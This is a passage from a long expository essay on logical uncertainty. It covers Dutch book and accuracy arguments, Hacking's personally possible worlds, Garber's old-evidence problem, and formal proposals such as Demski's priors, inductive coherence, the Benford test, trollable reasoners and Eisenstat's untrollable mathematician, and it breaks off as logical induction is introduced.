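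Many people dislike gambling, though, and a credence is more than a willingness to bet. In 1998, James Joyce proposed an argument that doesn't involve betting. Count a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, and measure the error of a credence by its squared difference from that value. The person with credence 0.51 in both S and its negation has a total error of 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002, whether S is true or false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total error of exactly 0.5, so they are more accurate in both cases. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, shows that the betting argument and the accuracy argument have the same structure. In both, the person's mistake is to choose something when an alternative is better in every possible world, so both arguments depend on which worlds count as possible.

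### A bet that only an impossible calculation would expose

The Dutch book argument for logical omniscience goes as follows:

1. Someone with credence p in a statement should be willing to sell a one-dollar ticket on it for any price above p dollars.
2. Credences are irrational if they lead a person to accept bets that together lose money in every possible world.
3. The possible worlds in premise 2 are the logically possible ones, and every logical truth is true in all of them.
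4. Suppose a person gives a logical truth a credence of 0.9. By premise 1 they should sell a ticket on it for 91 cents. By premise 3 the ticket costs them a dollar in every possible world, so they always lose nine cents.
5. By premise 2 their credence is irrational, and the same reasoning applies to any credence below 1. So rationality requires certainty about every logical truth.

The steps are valid, and the argument extends to arithmetic if the possible worlds are the models of its axioms. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), Ian Hacking discusses a problem that the statistician L. J. Savage saw in this conclusion, namely that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

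Suppose someone sells a ticket for eleven cents that pays a dollar if the digit sentence is true. If the digit is 7, they lose 89 cents, and would lose it in every model of Peano arithmetic. But it is hard to call the sale irrational when no adviser could have given them better advice.

Pettigrew locates the mistake in premise 3. If only the actual world counted, it would be irrational to turn down any lottery ticket that went on to win, but a rational choice isn't always the one that turns out best. Counting every world that is possible in the philosopher's broadest sense is still not enough. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so there is no possible world where Carmichael was a protégé of the activist Ella Baker and Ture was not. But someone who doesn't know that Carmichael changed his name can't be blamed for betting as if there were. Someone who doesn't know the proof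 of a statement seems just as blameless for betting as if it could be false.

Hacking proposed considering only personally possible worlds, which Pettigrew defines as those the reasoner has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. For someone who has never thought about whether there are infinitely many primes, these may include a world where the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are only finitely many. On this view, accepting bets that guarantee a loss is irrational only if they lose in every personally possible world, because only then could the person have foreseen the loss.

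The person who sold one ticket for eleven cents passes this test. Someone who sells a ticket on each of the ten possible digits for nine cents apiece collects 90 cents and owes a dollar, whatever the digit is. This seller fails the test if they have noticed that exactly one of the ten tickets must pay. Logical induction, covered in a later section, also weakens the Dutch book test, but by limiting what the bookmaker can compute.

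### Worlds that could not exist

To show what Hacking's proposal requires, Pettigrew uses three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B".

1. At first the reasoner hasn't noticed what C is. All eight combinations of true and false are personally possible, so any three credences are acceptable, even 0.9 for A and 0.2 for C.
2. The reasoner then notices that C is "A or B", which rules out four combinations. C must now be at least as probable as A and as B, and no more probable than the sum of the two.
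3. The reasoner then learns that A and B cannot both be true. Three combinations are left, and C's probability must equal the sum.

*Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* treats believing P more strongly than "P or Q" as a failure of ideal rationality. Hacking and Pettigrew treat it as a failure only in someone who has recognised that "P or Q" follows from P.

The four combinations that step 2 removes are impossible worlds. In one of them, A and B are both true but "A or B" is false. Philosophers disagree about what such a world could be. Takashi Yagisawa holds that impossible worlds are as concrete as our own, while Mark Jago constructs them from positive and negative facts. Another option is to treat a world as a set of sentences. Pettigrew's account works with any of these, as long as every sentence to which the reasoner assigns a credence is either true or false in each world.

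*Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) examines Robert Stalnaker's strategy, which keeps only possible worlds. The strategy treats mathematical ignorance as ignorance about language, so a person who is unsure of the digit sentence is unsure whether those symbols express a necessary truth. It also treats human minds as fragmented, so people can fail to put together things they know. The part about language seems to fit unfamiliar notation better than long calculations, because a number theorist can know what every symbol in the digit sentence means and still have no idea what the digit is.

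### Learning by thinking, and the orbit of Mercury

I. J. Good allowed probabilities to change through thought alone in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). This fits how mathematicians work, but it leaves open what the new probability should be after a given piece of thinking. Daniel Garber proposed an answer in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) because of a puzzle about physics.

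Astronomers had known for more than half a century that the point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun advances in a way they could not explain. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it accounted for this. On the usual definition, evidence e confirms a hypothesis h if P(h | e) is greater than P(h). But the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that when e is already known, P(e) = 1, and so

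P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e) = P(h).

On this definition, Mercury's orbit could give no support to Einstein's theory.

According to Garber, Einstein became more confident in his theory because he discovered that it implied the advance of Mercury's perihelion, which was already known. A logically omniscient reasoner could never make such a discovery, because it would see all the consequences of a hypothesis as soon as anyone proposed it. The Mercury case shows that assuming omniscience misrepresents even how people learn from observation, where philosophers had accepted it as a harmless simplification. Garber also thought it absurd in itself to require omniscience, since he considered it no more irrational not to know the first prime above a million than not to know how many books the Library of Congress has.

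Garber first considers a model he calls evolving probability, in which a reasoner who learns that h implies e sets P(e | h) to 1 and then adjusts other credences until they are coherent again. The model does not determine whether P(h) should rise, fall or stay the same, and it requires a different rule for learning logical facts than for learning from observation. It also fails in the Mercury example, where e is already certain, because P(e | h) is already 1 and the reasoner has nothing to change.

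He prefers to treat "h implies e" as a sentence with its own credence, and to condition on it like any other evidence. He constrains its meaning only by requiring that someone certain of both h and "h implies e" be certain of e. In his numerical example, e is already certain, and the credences are as follows.

| | h implies e | h does not imply e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
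| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

When the reasoner learns that h implies e, only the first column is left, and the probability of h rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

This shows that old evidence can support a new theory, but not that it has to. If the top row were 0.1 and 0.3 and the bottom row 0.3 and 0.3, the probability of h would again start at 0.4, but the same discovery would lower it to 0.25. Garber accepted that someone would have to check whether scientists such as Einstein had credences that would make the discovery raise the theory's probability. Glymour agreed that the discovery of a logical connection matters most, but he thought this made credences secondary. He wanted to know what kind of connection makes evidence relevant to a theory.

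Garber's method works because it treats "h implies e" as a single unit, ignoring its internal structure. He compares the method to a hand-held calculator that contains only the sentences needed for one problem, rather than a robot that knows the whole language of science. Even in this limited language, the reasoner must be certain of every tautology. Pettigrew gives the example of a student who has just learned truth tables and is working through Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p), then p". The student can reasonably become more confident with each of the four rows. Garber's method would require the student to be certain of the law before starting, but Hacking's would not.

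Pettigrew adds that conditioning on a sentence cannot cover all logical learning. Someone who notices that C is "A or B" has not learned the truth of any sentence they had a credence in. The discovery removes some cases directly, and the reasoner should then rescale the weights on the others. Suppose a reasoner who knows that C is "A or B" has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. These come from weights of 2/12 on both A and B, 1/12 on A alone, 6/12 on B alone and 3/12 on neither. Finding out that A and B exclude each other removes the case where both are true. Dividing the remaining weights by their sum, 10/12, gives new credences of 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in C. Any plan for updating that doesn't fit this pattern exposes the reasoner to a sure loss over time.

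### When ignorance of logic is a fault

One objection to holding people responsible only for what they have worked out is that someone who never thinks would seem beyond criticism. Hacking answered it with a theorem that Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, getting free information before a decision never lowers the expected value of the choice, and raises it if the information might change the choice. Reasoning takes time and effort, so a person ought to do it when the expected gain outweighs them.

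For example, suppose a ticket costs one dollar and pays ten dollars if a certain digit of pi is 7. With a credence of 0.1, buying it without knowing the digit has an expected gain of zero. Someone who could learn the digit first would buy only if it was 7, and would gain nine dollars with probability 0.1, or 90 cents on average. They should therefore compute the digit if that costs less than 90 cents. Computing the thousandth digit costs less than that, so a person with a laptop who guesses instead is open to criticism. No budget would be enough to settle the digit sentence, so by this account the person who sold the ticket for eleven cents is not open to criticism.

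Pettigrew concludes that a being for whom thinking took no resources should be logically omniscient. It would not have to know every empirical fact, because observation would still take some. Declan Smithies also defends omniscience as a requirement of ideal rationality, for different reasons. But such a being could not be just a very fast computer, because no program can compute a coherent probability assignment for Peano arithmetic. The ideal may still help us judge whether one state of belief is better than another, since each new proof rules out worlds that the ideal reasoner would also exclude.

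Pettigrew does not explain how a line of reasoning rules out a world. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that standard Bayesian theory assumes everything is instantly accessible to the agent. He would like a more realistic model that doesn't depend on the details of how a particular mind stores information, but thinks one may be impossible to build.

### Where the numbers could come from

Hacking's kind of coherence is also very permissive. A reasoner who knows that exactly one digit is correct must have ten credences that sum to 1, but may put 0.97 on the digit 7 for no reason. Someone who said 97% would therefore be as coherent as the person who said 10%, so we need something besides the avoidance of sure loss to explain why 10% is better.

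John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap thought that logic itself could determine probabilities. On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly one statement supports another. Like implication, this relation does not depend on what anyone believes. Carnap distinguished logical probability from long-run frequency and worked mostly on the logical kind.

The logical interpretation is hard to apply to mathematics mainly because it doesn't account for unfinished calculations. If the axioms are the evidence and they imply the digit sentence, they support it to degree 1. To get 0.1, we would have to count as evidence only what the reasoner has derived so far, and allow the reasoner to have missed some of its consequences. The probability would then depend on the reasoner, which the logical interpretation was meant to avoid.

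Carnap's language is also too simple for arithmetic. Hosni and Landes describe it as having names for individuals and finitely many properties, but no relations, functions or equality symbol. One of his axioms is that swapping names never changes a probability. This is sensible for ravens, but it would give "4 is prime" and "7 is prime" the same probability before any evidence.

Frequencies among similar statements give a more direct reason for 10%. The digit 7 occurs 99,800 times in the first million decimals of pi, so about a tenth of the statements "the nth digit is 7" are true in that range. De Finetti showed how someone can use such frequencies without any notion of physical chance. If the order of a long series of cases doesn't affect a person's credences, those credences behave as if each case were an independent draw with a fixed but unknown frequency, which the person learns about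 from the cases seen so far.

It is hard to decide which statements count as similar, which is known as the reference class problem. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is a statement about primes that has survived extensive checking, a famous problem that has gone unproved for more than a century, and a Π2 sentence. Each of these classes may contain a different proportion of true statements. The members whose truth value we know are also a biased sample, because they were easy enough to settle. De Finetti's theorem does not help here, because it assumes that the reasoner already judges the cases to be interchangeable.

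### Settling a bet on an English sentence

No axioms fix the range of possibilities for an ordinary-language claim, so people have to fix it themselves. Hosni and Landes imagine someone who knows nothing about a sport and wants a credence that a friend will win her next match. An even split gives 1/2 if the only outcomes are win and lose, but 1/3 if a draw is also possible. Bad weather might also cancel the match, the league might collapse, or officials might annul the result because someone bribed the referee. Listing every possibility is nearly impossible, so forecasters add a catch-all for "anything else". A bet on the match then needs a rule for the catch-all, such as returning everyone's money.

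People also need to agree on what the words in a statement mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "Jones is in Spain at the moment" as an example of a sentence that can have any degree of certainty. Suppose two people both know that Jones is on a ferry just inside Spanish waters. One gives the sentence a credence of 0.9 and the other 0.2. They disagree only about what counts as being in Spain, but a reader who saw just the two numbers couldn't tell that they agree about where Jones is.

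They could bet instead on "Jones's phone is on Spanish soil at noon". This is easy to check, but Jones might have left the phone in a hotel. The same problem arises with the first section's claim that a world model M accurately describes a machine's surroundings. Engineers could replace that claim with "in a thousand hours of tests, M predicts the sensor readings to within 2%". But if all the tests took place in summer, the replacement could be true even though M leaves out the ice that blocks the sensor in winter. Making a claim easier to settle often changes its meaning, so a high probability for the replacement may not carry over to the original.

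Some bets are never fully settled. The economist Jean-Yves Jaffray studied bets that pay only if the available information establishes the claim. Imagine an urn in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and a judge announces only whether it is red. Dollar tickets on "blue" and on "green" can never pay, so each is worth nothing. A ticket on "blue or green" pays whenever the ball is not red, so it is worth 67 cents. These prices break the addition rule, yet no bookmaker can exploit them. Jaffray proved that the safe prices for such bets are exactly the Dempster–Shafer belief functions, a generalisation of probability in which the values of a claim and its negation can sum to less than 1.

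Formal sentences raise the same issue if only a proof settles the bet. If tickets pay only on a proof in Peano arithmetic, neither a ticket on the Gödel sentence G nor one on not-G will ever pay, although G is true of the ordinary numbers if that system is consistent. The fair price of such a ticket reflects the chance that someone will find a proof, and that chance may be well below the probability that the sentence is true.

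### Borderline cases

A settlement rule doesn't help much if the claim uses a word like "heap" and the pile is borderline. On one account, truth comes in degrees, and "this is a heap" can be half true. On a rival account, which Timothy Williamson defended in *Vagueness* (1994), every pile either is or is not a heap. There is then an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, but nobody can find out what it is, so any probability strictly between 0 and 1 measures our ignorance.

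Both accounts can handle an old paradox. If 10,000 grains make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a heap remains even after all 10,000 grains have been removed one at a time.

If there is a sharp boundary, exactly one of the 10,000 steps is false. Someone with no idea where the boundary lies would give each step a probability of 0.9999. But the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can be as large as the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Here that sum is 1, so the conclusion may be certainly false even though each step is almost certain.

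If truth has degrees, we can say that n grains make a heap to degree n/10,000. In Jan Łukasiewicz's logic for degrees of truth, when the second part of an "if … then" statement is less true than the first, the statement falls short of full truth by the difference. Each step from n grains to n − 1 is therefore true to degree 0.9999, and over 10,000 steps the losses add up, so the conclusion that 0 grains make a heap is true to degree 0.

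The accounts differ on a pile of 5,000 grains. On the sharp-boundary view, "it is a heap" and "it is not a heap" each have probability 0.5, and "it is and it isn't" has probability 0. On the usual rule for degrees of truth, a statement joined by "and" is as true as its less true part, so "it is and it isn't" is half true. Some people think this suits a borderline case, and others think a contradiction should never be even half true.

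Łukasiewicz's logic has a second kind of "and", which adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. If "it is a heap" has degree 0.5, this gives degree 0 to "it is a heap and it is not a heap", but also to "it is a heap and it is a heap". Hosni and Landes use a similar example to show why the probability of an "and" statement can't be calculated from the probabilities of its two parts alone. When a statement and its negation each have probability 0.5, joining the statement to itself must give 0.5 and joining it to its negation must give 0, even though the parts have the same probabilities in both cases. A degree of truth is therefore a different quantity from a credence, even when both are 0.5.

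The two accounts also lead to different bets. If truth comes in degrees, a one-dollar ticket on "this is a heap" can pay 50 cents when the statement is half true. A credence is then an average of possible payments. For example, if a hidden pile is equally likely to be a heap to degree 0.8 or to degree 0.2, the ticket is worth 50 cents. Jeff Paris and Daniele Mundici extended de Finetti's theorem to bets of this kind. If there is a sharp boundary, all the usual rules of probability hold and the ticket should pay a dollar or nothing. But no judge can ever tell which in a borderline case, so the bet is never settled. Forecasters usually avoid the choice by stipulating how many grains make a heap.

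### Taste and value

"Liquorice is delicious" may have no truth value. If it only expresses a liking, there is nothing to be sure or unsure of, and "I'm 70% sure that liquorice is delicious" is either a mistake or a way of reporting a mild liking. The sentence might also be true relative to each person's taste, and then it can have a probability only once a person is named. Claims such as "eating meat is wrong" are harder, because many people think there is a right answer but are unsure what it is. Philosophers who believe in moral facts can accept a credence of 0.7 in such a claim, though they cannot name an observation that would settle a bet on it.

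A reasoner may also be unsure whether a claim has a truth value. Suppose someone assigns probability 0.3 to "true", 0.1 to "false" and 0.6 to "neither". A ticket that pays a dollar only if the claim is true is worth 30 cents to them. If the seller also refunds the ticket's price in the "neither" case, the fair price p satisfies p = 0.3 + 0.6p, so it is 75 cents. Either 0.3 or 0.75 could be called "the probability of the claim", so a person who reports a number needs to specify whether it is conditional on the claim having a truth value.

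Another option is to replace a judgement of taste with a claim that a survey could test. "Most adults in this town like liquorice" is true or false and easy to check, but it isn't itself a judgement of taste. Moral claims differ even more from claims about majority opinion, since a majority can be wrong. A later section describes how Scientist AI, a proposed system that would estimate probabilities for claims without pursuing goals of its own, is meant to treat contested claims.

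### The two kinds side by side

| | Formal sentence | Ordinary-language claim |
|---|---|---|
| Truth conditions | Exact once the structure is chosen, such as the ordinary numbers | Depend on an agreed reading, and may give out in borderline cases or judgements of taste |
| Space of possibilities | Models of the axioms for an ideal reasoner, or whatever a bounded reasoner has not ruled out | A list that people draw up, with a catch-all for what they left out |
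| Evidence | Proofs, partial calculations, checked instances and the record of similar statements | Observation, testimony and the record of similar events |
| Settlement | A proof or disproof, which may be out of reach or may not exist | A stated condition and someone to judge it, often for a narrower claim than the original |
| Closure under logical operations | "Not", "and" and "or" always produce another sentence, though a bounded reasoner may miss how it relates to the others | Unreliable where words are vague, readings shift or a part has no truth value |
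| Typical failure | Credences that conflict with a consequence nobody has derived yet | A precise number for a claim that people read in different ways |

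## Assignments that respect only the consequences found so far

Under Hacking's proposal, reasoners are responsible only for what they have worked out, but the proposal does not specify which deductions count as worked out, or what probability a sentence should have before it is proved or disproved. No program can compute a coherent assignment for arithmetic, so several researchers have designed procedures that enforce logical relations only once they have been deduced.

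### A finite stock of sentences

Haim Gaifman, who formulated the condition on general laws in 1964, returned to the subject in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). One of his examples, which Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) quotes, is the mathematician Mersenne's belief that 2^67 − 1 is prime. It is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. This belief, together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication, implied that 0 = 1, but he could still reason sensibly about numbers.

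As Demski describes it, Gaifman's method takes a finite list of sentences and assigns probabilities only to those. The probabilities have to respect a deduction only if every line of it is on the list. For the digit sentence and its nine alternatives, the list can include the short proof that exactly one is true and leave out the enormous calculation that would show which one, so each can have probability 0.1.

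But like Hacking's kind of coherence, the method allows a probability of 0.97 for the digit 7. The results also depend on the list, since adding a single intermediate line can complete a deduction and force two probabilities to change, even without a new observation or proof.

### Random theories

Demski's own method covers a whole first-order language. It starts from a random generator of sentences, such as a grammar that picks each symbol with a fixed probability, so that short sentences come up more often than long ones. The procedure is:

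1. Draw a sentence at random.
2. Keep it unless it contradicts the sentences kept so far.
3. Repeat for ever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that the procedure eventually keeps it. Every theorem has probability 1, because the generator eventually produces it and the procedure keeps it, since a theorem never contradicts a consistent list. Demski proves that the other rules of coherence also hold.

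Suppose, for example, that the generator has only five sentences, all equally likely: A, not-A, B, not-B and "A implies B". Drawing not-A before A excludes A, and so does drawing both "A implies B" and not-B before A. No pair of the other sentences excludes not-A. Counting the possible orders gives A a probability of 53/120, or about 0.44.

In a real language, no program can always tell whether a new sentence contradicts the list, so Demski approximates the probability of A with repeated trials. Each trial draws sentences until it reaches A or not-A, discarding any sentence found to cause a contradiction within the time allowed. Later trials get more time, and the share of trials that end in A converges to the probability of A. In the five-sentence example, A would have an even chance in a trial too short to detect the contradiction between A, "A implies B" and not-B.

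This approximation treats a theorem whose proof has not been found exactly like a sentence that has no proof. Demski expected that checking instances would still tend to raise the probability of a general law, but could not make this precise. Even in the ideal version, the probability of a law need not approach 1 as more of its instances are confirmed.

Paul Christiano wanted a procedure that a computer could run in reasonable time. The abstract of his *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (MIRI, 2014) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to first-order sentences and updates them on observations. According to the abstract, the hard part is relaxing logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner without losing useful inferences or the ability to learn from evidence. Christiano also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains what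 we can observe in the physical world.

### Worlds that may turn out to be impossible

In *On Learning to Prove*, Huang (2019) puts weights on descriptions of possible worlds, some of which have hidden contradictions. The descriptions come from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who found a way to list all the possibilities that sentences of a given depth can distinguish. A sentence's depth is the largest number of "every" and "some" phrases nested inside one another. The list is finite even if the world contains infinitely many things, because each description specifies which kinds of individual exist rather than listing individuals one by one.

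Suppose the language has one relation, "less than", and the depth is 2. An individual x either is or isn't less than itself, which gives two options. A second individual can relate to x and to itself in eight ways, and any combination of these eight may occur, which gives 2^8 = 256 options. There are therefore 2 × 256 = 512 kinds of individual. A description specifies which of these kinds exist, so there are 2^512 descriptions.

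Every sentence of depth 2 is equivalent to the claim that one of a certain set of these descriptions is correct, and the sentence's probability is the sum of their weights. A simple test exposes some of the contradictory descriptions. The others fail the test only after the reasoner splits them into finer descriptions at greater depths. When a description fails, the reasoner moves its weight to the nearest surviving alternatives in proportion to their current weights. In the limit, only consistent descriptions have any weight.

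Before then, equivalent sentences can have different probabilities. For example, if D and E are two self-contradictory descriptions that the test has not yet exposed, "D" and "D and E" are logically equivalent, since neither can be true. But D still has some weight, while "D and E" has probability 0 because any two descriptions exclude each other. Huang accepts this because a reasoner that had to give equivalent sentences equal probabilities would need a complete theorem prover before it could assign any. At every stage, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1, and "S and T" is never more probable than S. Hintikka had already suggested that undetected contradictions of this kind could serve as impossible worlds, and they give Hacking's personally possible worlds a concrete form.

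The obstacle is that the number of descriptions grows faster than exponentially with depth, and Huang calls the analysis a thought experiment. Grouping similar descriptions would save space, but the prover would miss some theorems. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020) represents the scheme geometrically, with one axis for each description and mutually exclusive sentences at right angles, but the number of dimensions is just as large.

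### Constraining the guesses as well as their limit

A program can converge to a coherent assignment and still give a theorem any probability it likes until the moment it finds the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues try to prevent this in *Inductive Coherence*. Write Mₙ(S) for a program's nth guess at the probability of S. Their conditions concern lists of sentences that some other program can write out quickly, meaning that the time it needs to reach the nth sentence is at most polynomial in n. They compare the nth guess with the nth sentence on the list:

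- The guess for a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each sentence on a list provably implies the next, Mₙ(nth sentence) converges.
- If there are three lists, and for every n the axioms prove that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true (even if they don't settle which), the three guesses sum to 1 in the limit.

Most of the strength comes from the last condition. If one quickly written list contains only theorems and the other two repeat a contradiction forever, the axioms prove each time that exactly one of the three sentences is true. The guesses for the contradictions tend to 0, so the guesses for the theorems must tend to 1. This holds even if the shortest proofs grow so fast that the program never has time to find the nth proof by its nth guess. The same condition makes the program's guesses reflect that two sentences are equivalent, or that a computation cannot output both 0 and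 1, before it can check the individual cases. Since a list may repeat one sentence forever, the guesses for each sentence converge, and their limits form a coherent assignment.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a variant of Demski's algorithm meets the conditions. It draws random programs instead of random sentences, and accepts or rejects all of a program's output as a unit. A short program that lists infinitely many theorems therefore has a good chance of being accepted early, which adds all of those theorems at once. The nth guess involves running 2^n programs for 2^n steps each and searching proofs up to length 2^n, so the algorithm is far too slow to use.

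It also has a problem that more speed would not fix. Consider the sentences "the 10^(10^n)th digit of pi is d", with one list for each d from 0 to 9. The digit sentence is the tenth entry on the list for d = 7. All ten lists are quick to write, so the ten guesses for each n must sum to 1 in the limit. But no condition makes 0.1 a better guess than 0.97 for any one of them. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reason to expect their algorithm to converge to 0.1.

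### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses this missing ability. The test is named after Benford's law, under which the first digit in many collections of numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). This is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9.

The powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law. The base-10 logarithm of 3^k is k times log₁₀ 3, and 3^k begins with 1 exactly when the fractional part of that logarithm is below log₁₀ 2, or 0.30103. As k increases, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of them fall below that value. For example, six of the first twenty powers of 3 begin with 1.

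The test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first is 3^3 = 27, the second is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. Probably nobody will ever know the first digit of the third number. Someone who has to give a quick probability that it is a 1 can hardly do better than log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. A program passes the test if the probabilities it assigns to "the nth number begins with 1" tend to log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

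A program that answers 1/2 until it finds a proof gets the first two numbers right, since they begin with 2 and 7. From the third on it has no time to find a proof, because the numbers outgrow even the test's very generous time limits, so its answers stay at 1/2 instead of approaching 0.301. Yet with unlimited time it would settle all these sentences, so it can still be coherent in the limit. Demski's and Christiano's methods both aim for coherence in the limit, which Garrabrant and colleagues argue only weakly constrains what a reasoner believes at any finite time.

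The target of 30.1% rests on two unproved assumptions. One is that this sequence follows Benford's law, which seems likely. The other is that no quick program can pick out a group of its numbers that begin with 1 more or less often than usual. If every third number began with 1, 30.1% would be a poor probability for those numbers.

A programmer could pass the test by typing in 0.301, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general version. It covers any quickly recognisable class of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin that comes up "true" with probability p. More exactly, let a quick program select some members of the class. Among its first m selections, the share of true sentences must differ from p by less than

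c × (length of the program in bits) × √(log log m) / √m,

where c is a constant. Real coin tosses stay within a bound of this kind. To pass, a program's probabilities for the sentences in every such class must tend to that class's p.

Their algorithm does so as follows:

1. Given a sentence, consider every short program that picks out a class containing it.
2. Look at the members of each class that are already settled, and compare the share of true ones with each candidate probability.
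3. Repeat the comparison on smaller groups within the class, as selected by other short programs, and mark a candidate down if a simple group disagrees with it.
4. Return the candidate that does best against its worst comparison, with a preference for simple classes.

This gives a partial answer to the reference class problem from the previous section. A good class is simple, and no quick way of subdividing it improves the prediction. The algorithm is again too slow for practical use. It is also not designed to satisfy the rules of probability in the limit, which inductive coherence does guarantee. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* likewise separates the ability to recognise logical relations between claims from the ability to recognise how often similar claims have been true. Logical inductors, covered in the next section, have both abilities.

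### Proofs chosen by someone else

A reasoner that learns from proofs may not control which ones it sees. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that someone who selects the proofs can push a certain kind of reasoner's credences up and down almost at will, without ever showing it anything false. The simplest version of the argument, which is mostly due to Garrabrant, assumes that

- a program can compute the reasoner's credences exactly,
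- the credences respect "and", "or" and "not",
- no theorem of Peano arithmetic has credence 0, and
- the reasoner responds to a proof by conditioning on the sentence proved.

The argument relies on a fact close to Gödel's theorem, that no program that always stops can answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence. If such a program existed, we could construct a sentence R equivalent to "the program answers no when given R". If the program answers "no", the record of its run proves R, so it has answered "no" to a theorem. If it answers "yes", the record refutes R, so it has answered "yes" to a refutable sentence.

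Now let x be any sentence with a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

1. Some theorem t has P(t | x) of at most 1/2. Otherwise P(t | x) would be above 1/2 for every theorem and below 1/2 for every refutable sentence, and computing it would separate the two.
2. Since t is a theorem, "x implies t" is a theorem too. Show the reasoner a proof of it.
3. "x, and x implies t" is equivalent to "x and t", which is at most half as probable as x. So conditioning removes at least half the weight on x.
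4. If x is false, "x implies t" is automatically true, so the weight on not-x is unaffected. The odds on x therefore fall by at least half.
5. The new credences satisfy the same assumptions, so the process can be repeated.

If the credence in x starts at 0.5, ten such theorems lower the odds on x to 1 in 1,024 or less. Using not-x in place of x raises the credence instead. Demski compares this to the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that uses the axiom of choice to show that a ball can be cut into a few pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Mathematicians who learn this may come to doubt the axiom, because it has a consequence they had thought unlikely.

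Demski first proved a version of this result for reasoners who condition on "t is provable" instead of on t. In that version, adding well-chosen theorems to any series of proofs makes the reasoner's credences in some undecidable sentences swing forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. Credences in provable or disprovable sentences are also vulnerable until the reasoner sees the proof or disproof. Demski worries less about adversaries than about a reasoner whose own search happens to find proofs in a misleading order.

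One reply is that the reasoner should consider how someone selected the proofs. A person who sees only red balls from a mixed pit draws different conclusions if they suspect that someone is picking out the red ones. Demski had no good way to model this, and a follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, sketches an argument that manipulation is fairly easy because the manipulator can also use theorems that reduce the odds by less than half.

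Giving up conditioning would block the argument, but Demski had a reason to want conditioning. An agent planning for a possible proof would want its later self to respond in the way that looks best beforehand, and conditioning does this. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski later doubted some of the assumptions that had led from this idea to conditioning on provability.

### A reasoner that selected proofs cannot push to the extremes

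Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents Sam Eisenstat's way to keep conditioning while avoiding the swings. Eisenstat's method draws sentences at random, like Demski's 2012 method, but rejects a sentence only if it contradicts earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A program can always check for such contradictions. The reasoner also treats the order of the draws as the order in which the world will reveal true sentences. When it sees a proof of S, it therefore conditions on "the next sentence revealed is S", not just on S. A program can compute the resulting probabilities to any accuracy.

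μ(S) is the chance that a single draw produces S. As long as the sentences seen so far don't settle S by those simple rules, S could be the next one revealed, so its probability is at least μ(S). The same is true of not-S, so the probability of S is at most 1 − μ(not-S). In the five-sentence example, A starts at about 0.44. If the reasoner sees a proof of "A implies B", the probability of A falls to 0.375. But no series of proofs that leaves A open can take its probability below 0.2 or above 0.8.

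The credences also converge. For any undecided sentence x, there is a large finite set of undecided sentences such that a long series of draws will almost certainly produce x or not-x before any undecided sentence outside the set. Once the reasoner has seen the last logical relation it will ever see within the set, further theorems barely change its credence in x. If it eventually sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, its credences converge to a coherent assignment that doesn't depend on the order in which it saw the theorems.

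In practice, the bounds meaningfully limit the probabilities of only a few sentences. The values of μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a μ of 0.01 or more. If a grammar picks each symbol from twenty equally likely ones, a given fifty-symbol sentence has a μ of about 1 in 10^65, and its probability can move almost anywhere between 0 and 1. A reader commenting on Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) objected that the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can still move across nearly the whole range.

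The reasoner also misses any contradiction that depends on "every" or "some" until it sees a sentence that states the contradiction explicitly. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explores replacing the simple consistency check with other quick checks, including one that encodes trust in a particular program's output.

Eisenstat's construction also fixes the reasoner's beliefs about where theorems come from. The reasoner assumes that theorems are drawn at random from μ and that every sentence will eventually be settled, even those with no proof or disproof. If someone is choosing theorems that all count against A, the reasoner never learns this, and after a long run of them it still expects the next one to be drawn at random from μ.

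## Logical induction, or probabilities as market prices

Eisenstat's reasoner starts with an assumption about where theorems come from, and no sequence of theorems can change it. Logical induction needs no such assumption. Its reasoner lets a large collection of programs trade bets on sentences, and sets the prices so that no program can keep making money forever. A program that uses information the prices don't reflect will make money until the prices adjust.

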